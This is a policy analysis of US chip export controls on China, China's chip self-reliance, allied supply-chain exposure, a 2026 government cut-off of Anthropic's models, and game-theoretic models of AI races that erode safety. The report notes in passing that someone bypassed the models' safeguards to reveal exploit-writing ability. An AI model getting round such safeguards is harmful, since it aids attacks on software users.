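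Chinese government support for open-source technology predates the chip controls. A 2015 national strategy encouraged open innovation, and the Five-Year Plan that began in 2021 made open source part of digital policy. Sanctions have probably made openness more attractive by keeping compute scarce, but companies still keep some of their strongest models closed when they expect to earn more that way. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed while it released many smaller Qwen models, and Moonshot had not released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when that model became China's best in October 2026.

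## Have the sanctions slowed China or hastened its independence?

The sanctions have probably both slowed China and hastened its independence. Chinese developers are short of compute, and without the sanctions their best models would probably be closer to the American ones. The sanctions have also brought Chinese chipmakers customers that state policy alone had failed to attract. The shortage is slowing Chinese models now, while China is unlikely to make enough chips of its own before the 2030s.

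### The case for restriction

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that compute decides who leads in AI, that China cannot soon replace the compute Washington withholds, and that the time gained is valuable. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes much the same case. The AI company competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from rules that hold them back.

McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves compute as the only American advantage. The compute in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a shortage of compute translates into a delay. Suppose a country has *n* times less compute than its rival, and both put the same share of it into their largest run. The weaker country then reaches any given size of run later by:

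delay in years = ln(n) / ln(4.2)

| Compute advantage | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 7 months |
| 4.2-fold | 12 months |
| 7-fold | 16 months |
| 11-fold | 20 months |
| 17.6-fold | 24 months |

Anthropic says that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. The formula gives a lead of 20 months for that ratio, so the claim is plausible. But the United States has already received about seven times as much compute as China, for which the formula gives 16 months, while most testers have measured a lead of only four to eight. Chinese developers make up the difference through efficient designs, distillation and rented chips.

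Anthropic replies that efficiency cannot replace compute, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. It quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

To replace those chips, a Chinese developer needs enough for its own models, not as many as Nvidia sells worldwide. Huawei's whole output for 2026 equals about 880,000 H100s, and a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. McGuire calculated that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's, but matching Nvidia's output is too high a standard.

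But many companies share that output. In a leaked transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting, which the company has not confirmed, its founder reportedly said he had asked for 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, had received 16,000, and expected the shortage to last about three years, according to James. The computing power needed to train frontier models also keeps rising. Epoch AI's optimistic forecast has Huawei's output growing up to 20-fold by 2030, or about 2.1-fold a year, which is half the rate at which the largest training runs have grown. McGuire expected Huawei to launch its first chip better than Nvidia's H200 no earlier than the end of 2027, but Huawei has since brought the launch forward to early 2027.

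To show why gaining time matters, Anthropic cites its Mythos Preview model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to find and exploit those bugs. Anthropic also expects a lead to grow on its own, because models increasingly help build their successors.

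In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, doubts that any lead in AI lasts. The article notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. It argues against dropping safety rules to stay ahead, but sanctions rest on the same hope of a durable lead. The gap has not kept closing at that pace, which weakens this evidence. Rivals do copy each new ability within months, but by then the leader has usually developed another. A lead of that length gives enough time to patch a browser, but not to replace the old equipment in a power station.

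### The case against restriction

Nvidia's Jensen Huang spent months in 2025 arguing that restrictions would force American chipmakers to cede the Chinese market to local rivals, mainly Huawei, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s Huang Wins China Reprieve in Rare Trade War Reversal*. Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser at the time, agreed with Huang. Other critics argue that scarcity forces Chinese developers to become more efficient, and that lost sales reduce the revenue that funds American research.

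The history of China's chip industry supports Huang's point about the protected market. Chinese-made chipmaking tools had only 10–15% of the domestic market before the controls tightened, despite state support since 2014, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A senior American official told CSIS that even before October 2022, China's determination on a scale of one to ten "was already an eleven" (*China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*). But Chinese toolmakers had few willing buyers, because Chinese companies preferred better foreign products until the sanctions took that choice away.

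Selling chips to China does not necessarily keep it dependent on them, though Sacks and others argued that sales would discourage Chinese competitors. Chinese companies ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, nearly three times its stock, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. But Beijing has let only a small fraction of them into the mainland. Officials see American chips as a stopgap while domestic makers catch up, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Beijing can therefore import Nvidia chips for the work that Chinese chips do badly and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei.

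McGuire thought Beijing was refusing the weaker H20 as a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. Washington then approved the better H200, but Beijing kept most of the shipments out. Beijing may still be bargaining. Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group thought in January that it wanted bigger concessions. McGuire had also warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Deliveries have been far below that number, which weakens the warning.

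The lost-revenue argument is weak for Nvidia today. Its licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, which had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). Losing those sales would barely affect its research budget. Lost sales would do more harm to companies that depend on China and have gained less from the AI boom. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from another Washington think tank, models the damage to American chipmakers' revenue, research and jobs if they lost the whole Chinese market. The present rules are much less severe, since American companies can still sell China many ordinary chips.

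### What happened to the companies

Economists have compared companies that the sanctions touched with similar companies that they did not.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at the 30 American and allied companies in a leading index of chip shares. It counted a company as affected if its managers said so on calls with investors, and compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. After Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, research spending rose by about 30% at affected and unaffected companies alike, while patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68% at affected companies and 27% at the others.

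The CSIS study shows that the 2022 controls did not cause a visible collapse in research, but it does not show that sanctions encourage research. The controls covered advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, so the affected companies were the ones best placed to profit from the AI boom that began at about the same time. CSIS itself offers this explanation, along with government subsidies.

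*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, examines American suppliers in all industries whose Chinese customers Washington had put on its export blacklists, and compares them with companies of similar size in the same industry. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% more than market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million in market value each and $130 billion in all. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and over three years they did not find new customers at home or in friendly countries. Their capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that they still expected to grow.

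The paper also found that Chinese customers replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from foreign companies not covered by the rules. Purchases from ASML of the Netherlands rose until the Dutch government restricted the company's exports years later. Competitors elsewhere therefore gained some of the business that American suppliers lost.

The blacklist hurt the Chinese companies on it. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 companies on the Entity List with similar companies that were listed later or never. Listing cut revenue by about 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%, and most of the losses persisted. It had no significant effect on solvency, so the companies seldom seemed close to failing.

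The study may overstate both how often listed companies survive and how much their owners lose. It had usable data for only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organisations listed by Washington, and it left out any company with fewer than three years of accounts after its listing, so companies that collapsed quickly would be missing. A listed company may also have moved business to a new affiliate, in which case its accounts would show a loss that its owners did not suffer. Because the data end in 2024, the three-year rule also excludes companies listed in 2023 and 2024.

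Companies that shrink under sanctions can still do more research. Albertson and colleagues review a study of a 2007 American rule that restricted exports with possible military uses. It found that Chinese companies exposed to the rule raised their research spending by roughly 50% and filed more patents. Several studies of the Entity List found similar increases. After Beijing restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, innovation also rose in the industries outside China that used them. But a company that can no longer buy a part must spend money to reinvent it, so higher research spending may only bring it back to where it was.

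### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The November 2026 rule on rented chips shows the effect on models more directly. On 26 November Reuters reported that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had missed its target of releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. A source quoted in the report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of that size.

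The rule cannot explain the first part of the delay, because it had been in force for only a week and data centres that already served Chinese customers had until February to get a licence. One of the sources blamed American companies' own safeguards against distillation, which are not sanctions. Chinese developers told The Information that American models now give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model, according to a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. People at DeepSeek reportedly estimated that a complete block on distillation would widen their gap with the best American models to nine months, from three to six months now.

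Moonshot has more to lose from the rule itself, because it rents most of its training compute abroad. It expects the time between major releases to stretch from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and the next flagship, K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. All else being equal, Moonshot would then be about six months further behind than at its usual pace. These forecasts come from anonymous insiders and assume the worst case. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe.

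Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Alibaba's chief executive said that domestic chips would support all the company's training. The next day, the head of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, told staff that the company would adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster. The rule has threatened to delay Chinese models, and within days it pushed their developers towards Chinese suppliers.

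Earlier delays show that self-reliance can slow a developer down. In June 2025 insiders blamed the delay of a DeepSeek model on a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips (The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed*). By August, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) instead attributed the delay to DeepSeek's failure to train the model on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. Washington caused the shortage, but Beijing's preference for Huawei probably delayed DeepSeek as well.

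### The Soviet comparison

The United States has tried to hold back a rival's electronics industry before. Congress passed the Export Control Act in 1949, and Washington coordinated its restrictions on the Soviet bloc with allies through a committee called CoCom. The committee restricted transistor exports from the mid-1950s. Soviet agencies stole and smuggled much of what they could not buy. The historian Chris Miller recounts in *Chip War* (2022) how the Soviet chip industry devoted itself to copying American designs and stayed about five years behind, because each design was old by the time the copy was ready.

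On that account the controls, together with the Soviet choice to copy, preserved the American lead and produced no independent rival. Unlike the Soviet Union, China has a huge consumer market, rich internet companies that buy chips for profit, and decades of experience making electronics for the world. The Soviet chip industry sold mainly to the military and had no comparable source of money or practice. CoCom was also a joint system from the start, while Washington imposed the 2022 controls alone and then spent months persuading the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The Soviet case shows that smuggling and copying need not close a gap, but it is a weaker guide to China, which can also sell what it makes.

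### Why the effect is hard to measure

The effect of the sanctions is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China would have developed without them. The capability gap stayed at about seven months from 2023 to 2025, which critics can cite as evidence that the controls failed to widen it and supporters can cite as evidence that they stopped China from closing it. Comparing the years before and after the October 2022 controls mostly measures the worldwide AI boom that ChatGPT set off weeks later.

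Leaks also make the effect of the sanctions harder to measure. American designs still supplied about two thirds of China's compute in 2026, through legal sales, smuggling and rental. Any effect on Chinese models is therefore the effect of leaky controls. Strict controls might slow China more, but they might also push it further towards Huawei. Announcements change behaviour before a rule takes effect, as when Chinese buyers stockpiled memory in December 2024. Beijing's own import limits also reduce Chinese compute, so a study that looked only at the total would wrongly attribute the whole reduction to US sanctions.

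Even a perfect measure of today's models would miss the sanctions' longer-term downside, because a sale that Huawei wins in 2026 may not affect the gap between US and Chinese AI until the 2030s.

### Two years and ten years

For the period to about the end of 2028, the evidence favours the supporters of restriction. Huawei's output will remain small, Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips, and their staff expect longer delays. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that he expects the gap to widen in the near term. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 "a critical year", in which Chinese developers will find out whether Huawei's systems stay reliable through long training runs. The size of the American lead will depend on enforcement and on how far American companies can prevent distillation.

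The balance over ten years is less certain. Chan also expects the shift to domestic hardware to leave China less vulnerable to a cut-off. If Chinese factories master high-bandwidth memory and EUV lithography in the early 2030s, the United States will have lost both its leverage over Chinese developers and a large market for its chips. China was already working towards that goal, so the sanctions would have hastened it by some years at most, and the controls on chipmaking machines delay it.

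How the two periods weigh against each other depends on whether a lead in AI compounds. If models come to do most of the research on their successors, as Anthropic expects, an advantage of a year or two in 2028 could outweigh anything China's chip industry achieves by 2036. If new abilities keep spreading within months, the United States will have given up its leverage over Chinese developers for a temporary lead.

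## How exposed are the United States and its allies to the same pressure?

The United States depends on Taiwan for its most advanced chips, on South Korea for fast memory and on China for several minerals that chipmakers need. China has already used its minerals to win concessions from Washington. Epoch AI estimates that a chip shortage would hurt China's economy more than America's, though American AI companies would probably lose more than Chinese ones if Taiwan's factories stopped. Washington can also cut off its allies' access to American AI models, as it did for almost three weeks in June 2026.

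### Taiwan and South Korea

TSMC controlled about 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). The share of the world's chips made in the United States fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021. Even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, so a blockade of the island would delay them too.

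The danger to America's supply of Taiwanese chips is a war or blockade by China, which claims the island, since Taiwan's own government has no reason to cut off American buyers. American intelligence agencies do not think that Chinese leaders currently plan to invade in 2027, but Bloomberg Economics, in a study carried by Insurance Journal (2026), estimated that a war would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of the world's output. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, forecast in 2022 that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11%, according to Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concluded that, without earlier investment in other factories, Washington would have no good options.

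The two companies that sell 83% of the world's high-bandwidth memory are also based in a friendly country, South Korea. But ITIF (2026) argues that American policy neglects "second-degree dependence", or reliance on allied companies that themselves rely on China. East Asian multinationals with long-standing investments in China have found it hard to reduce their exposure. Beijing could therefore hurt an American buyer by pressuring its Asian supplier.

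### China's mineral controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electric vehicles, missile guidance and chipmaking. China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and refined 91%, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), so opening a mine elsewhere helps little without a refinery. China also supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (2026). It makes roughly half the world's printed circuit boards, which hold the chips in almost every electronic device. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that losing this supply would probably shut down American electronics factories in several industries.

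China began restricting exports of chip materials in August 2023 by requiring licences for gallium, used in power electronics and radio chips, and germanium, used in infrared optics and optical fibre. China supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024. Gallium's price rose sharply, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. In December 2024, after Washington restricted exports of memory chips and more chipmaking machines, China banned exports to the United States of both metals, antimony, and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds.

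In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths. In October it announced much wider controls. Companies anywhere would have needed Beijing's permission to export goods containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. China was claiming authority over goods made abroad, as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule.

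Beijing used its minerals to get an American technology restriction suspended. President Trump had threatened a 100% import duty and a ban on sales of critical software to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, but he and President Xi agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. China paused the October controls and the ban on mineral exports to the United States. Washington agreed to lower its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%. It also delayed the rule that would have extended its blacklist to listed companies' affiliates, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

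The truce left much of the Chinese system in place.

| Chinese measure | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
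| Wider controls, including the 0.1% rule | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on sales to the American military also remains in force. Chinese officials can use licences to slow deliveries without announcing a ban. Chinese rare-earth exports fell for three months in a row in 2025, then rose 75% between September and October. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, urged Beijing to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately".

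The truce expires on 10 January. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November without agreeing a longer truce, according to Miller in *The chip war's next battleground*, and Washington has since announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

China has put pressure on Europe too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took the chipmaker Nexperia out of the control of its Chinese parent, Wingtech. Beijing responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's factory in China, which disrupted supplies to carmakers, according to the Russian site Ferra.ru (2026). Talks eased the shortage, but the dispute intensified again in March 2026.

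### Why Epoch AI finds China more exposed

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The study includes indirect dependence on chips, which it traces through input–output tables that record how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose a carmaker spends $2 on chips and $10 on electronic parts for every $100 of cars it sells. If chips make up a fifth of the cost of those parts, the carmaker depends on $4 of chips, twice what it buys directly.

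Economists do this for all industries at once. If A is the table of what each industry needs from every other per dollar of output, then:

total inputs needed per dollar of final sales = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term counts direct purchases, the second counts suppliers' purchases, and so on down the chain. The tables must be detailed enough to show chips separately. The OECD paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* used data that separated chips from the wider computer and electronics industry.

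Epoch AI models two kinds of disruption, a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling of the American and Chinese economies. Models of this type simulate a Taiwan shock by removing the island's chips and tracing the shortage through every industry that uses them, in every country. They simulate decoupling by removing trade between the two rivals, so the damage depends on which suppliers each side has left. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate what supply restrictions would do to India. China's higher exposure probably reflects its large electronics industry, which puts chips into phones, computers and appliances for the whole world.

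Input–output tables measure the value of what industries buy, but that value can be a poor guide to which purchases are essential. Dan Kim, former chief economist of the US office that distributes chip subsidies, recalled hearing during the pandemic about billion-dollar cruise ships that shipyards could not finish because they lacked $2,000 worth of chips (ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*). The simplest models also assume that companies cannot switch suppliers or draw on stockpiles, so they overstate the damage to a country that has prepared, as China has.

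The data are also often old. An earlier Bloomberg study of a Taiwan war, described in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, used tables for 2018, before the AI boom. It needed separate models for financial shocks, which could now be severe in the United States. Chipmakers are expected to provide more than half of next year's profit growth in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Some chipmakers also depend on Chinese customers; AMD earned 22% of its 2025 revenue in China.

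For AI alone, the United States is probably more exposed than China to a blockade of Taiwan. American companies own or rent most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all the new ones they buy. Huawei has already lost TSMC as a supplier and has its dies made in China. A blockade would also cut off the American chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle, but China would still have a domestic supply, while the United States would have little beyond the output of its new factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Washington should use this dependence on Taiwan to persuade both Beijing and Americans that stability there serves them.

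### Factories in Arizona and refineries elsewhere

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, with $52 billion in subsidies for the chip industry. The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs, government stakes in companies and direct demands on executives. TSMC has committed more than $50 billion to three plants in Arizona and has agreed to add four by 2028. Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Texas, and Nvidia has promised to buy chips from TSMC's Arizona plants.

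These projects should raise American capacity by about half by 2030, according to Jacobs, but the country would still make about 10% of the world's chips, because other countries are building too. For advanced chips, below 10 nanometres, the Semiconductor Industry Association expected the United States to have almost 30% of the world's capacity by 2032, according to Ahram Online's *America’s Many Chip Vulnerabilities*. The administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, in January 2029. Taiwan has called a 40% shift of chip capacity to the United States "impossible", according to a Reuters report cited in the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

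Kim's office aimed for at least two American clusters of factories making the most advanced chips, and never expected subsidies to end the country's dependence on Taiwan. ChinaTalk's discussion with Kim suggests judging resilience by how long a country needs to recover from a supply cut-off. By that measure, two working clusters would help a great deal even if they met only part of demand, because the engineers, suppliers and designs needed to expand would already be there. The lack of chip packaging in the United States is a more serious weakness than the 10% share, since it can delay everything the new factories make.

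Mineral projects are further behind. Western governments have paid for new refineries and the reopening of old sites, but Tom's Hardware reported in November 2025 that none would produce at scale within a year. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers self-sufficiency unrealistic for the American chip industry and recommends mineral reserves and second suppliers that chipmakers have tested and approved in advance.

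Refineries outside China also have to compete with cheaper Chinese metal. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone, because Chinese companies have a protected home market and vast production capacity. It proposes that allies create a shared market without China for key products, large enough for their companies to invest. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative, is meant to coordinate allies' chip supply chains, and CNAS (2026) considers it vital. Europe and Taiwan are natural partners, since Europe leads in chipmaking equipment and Taiwan in manufacturing, but Maremonti's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* finds that the two have largely neglected joint crisis planning.

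### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the order covered every country, including allies, and foreign nationals working legally in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies that used them through large cloud services lost access at the same time.

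Officials reportedly acted after someone bypassed the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. A second letter on 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos, the more specialised model, to some trusted partners and to its own foreign employees. International users got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards, 19 days after the first letter.

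Washington had never enforced export controls against the use of a running model. It had generally not treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export, and its November rule on rented chips is legally vulnerable for the same reason. Washington published no criteria for the letter, which at first made no exception for allies. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that Washington might switch off overnight.

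Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, an ally, built its own system, Galileo, while China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. By the same reasoning, the June letter worked against the Trump administration's aim of having the world build on American AI. It raised the perceived risk of a cut-off, the same risk that pushes Chinese companies towards Huawei.

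American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a strong reason to keep serving foreign customers. But the letter immediately overrode that interest, and Washington may intervene again. A June executive order created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release, and other leading developers have reportedly given officials a say over who may use their most advanced systems.

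### What smaller countries can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to building its own frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a country that matched a $500 million run this year would need about $1.75 billion to keep up next year.

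Large budgets have not made countries self-reliant either. The European Union wants four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. It would have to import the chips, and the sites together would have fewer than the 550,000 in SpaceX's Colossus 2. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology, yet many of its chip purchases still need an American licence. About 70% of the national AI projects that CNAS tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

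Running a model is much cheaper than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could spend tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to build its own data centre, running open-weight or licensed models for sensitive government work. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost a few million, and a team to test and operate the systems would cost tens of millions a year. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes, so ten chips with 144 gigabytes each would be just enough to hold one copy. Serving a whole government would take many more chips, but far fewer than a training cluster has.

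Such a system would have kept working in June. It would be good enough for sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which software to patch first. It would be weaker against an attacker with a frontier model, because the best open models still trail the best closed ones in cyber tasks. Smaller countries therefore still need access to frontier models, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of that access. Countries can also share the cost of computing power with their neighbours.

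Governments can also restrict open models. In July 2026, reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese ones led 179 founders and companies to write to the administration defending them. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were lobbying the other way. China could stop its developers from publishing their best work. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own lawful copies of the weights, along with the machines to run them.

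## Does the rivalry make developers and governments less careful?

The rivalry probably does make both less careful, but it is only part of the cause. American officials have often cited China as a reason not to regulate AI, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause its work, partly because competitors might not do the same. But the leading American companies compete most closely with one another, so much of the pressure to hurry would remain if China fell far behind. Rivalry has also led governments and companies to do more testing and security work.

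### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. In the model, a team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, cutting precautions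 improves a team's chance of winning more than being capable does.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

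s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team sets its level of precautions at *s* = 0.5, and the winner causes a disaster half the time. If both took full precautions, each would have a 50% chance of building a working AI first, instead of 25%. But if only one team takes full precautions while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, and the risk of disaster falls only to about 44%.

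If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

To overtake a leader with safety *s* and lead Δ, the second team must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be *s* − Δ, compared with *s* × (1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety to that level and still win. At *e* = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 causes a disaster 70% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.6 does so 40% of the time.

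The table gives the total risk of disaster. The formulas apply when µ is small, and the percentages assume µ = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en) | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 − µn/[(n+1)(en−e+1)] | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 1 − µ/[e(n+1)] | 67% | 42%* | 83% |

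*Armstrong and colleagues give a longer formula for cases where µ is greater than *e*.

Hostility between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing about progress raises it too. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's progress, including their own. If they already know their own progress, learning about their rivals' progress can make them safer when hostility is low, but not when it is at its maximum.

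The model implies that sanctions may make the leader more careful by lengthening its lead, but may also make it less careful by increasing enmity. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.45 while enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the two effects cancel out and the leader's safety stays at 0.5.

People in an experiment behaved roughly as the model predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

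The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The state of the race mattered more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than 80% higher if the opponent had just done so, and players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. These last two findings are less certain because the researchers had not planned the analyses in advance. The experiment may also understate the danger, because unsafe players hurt only themselves, while an AI disaster would hurt other people too.

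### The argument that a lead buys time

Anthropic uses the same reasoning to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. In *The urgency of interpretability*, its chief executive, Amodei (2025), proposed export controls to create a "security buffer" for research into how AI models work. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that if Chinese developers were close behind, companies in both countries would release models faster and with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It expects that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for the technology.

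A lead in AI makes people safer only if the leader uses it to be more careful. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, but a country that slowed down to test its models would see its lead shrink. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains the problem using a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, and other AI research raises the level it has reached. The developer has to hold back when its capability is about to pass the safe level. If it develops models twice as fast, it has only half as long to use each generation for safety research before the next one replaces it.

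A government may also never feel far enough ahead to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

American developers' behaviour so far supports this objection. They led their Chinese rivals by about seven months from 2023 to 2025, yet in September 2026 Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that models had been improving "drastically fast" since the summer and that developers needed to slow down so that safety work could keep up. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei also said that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

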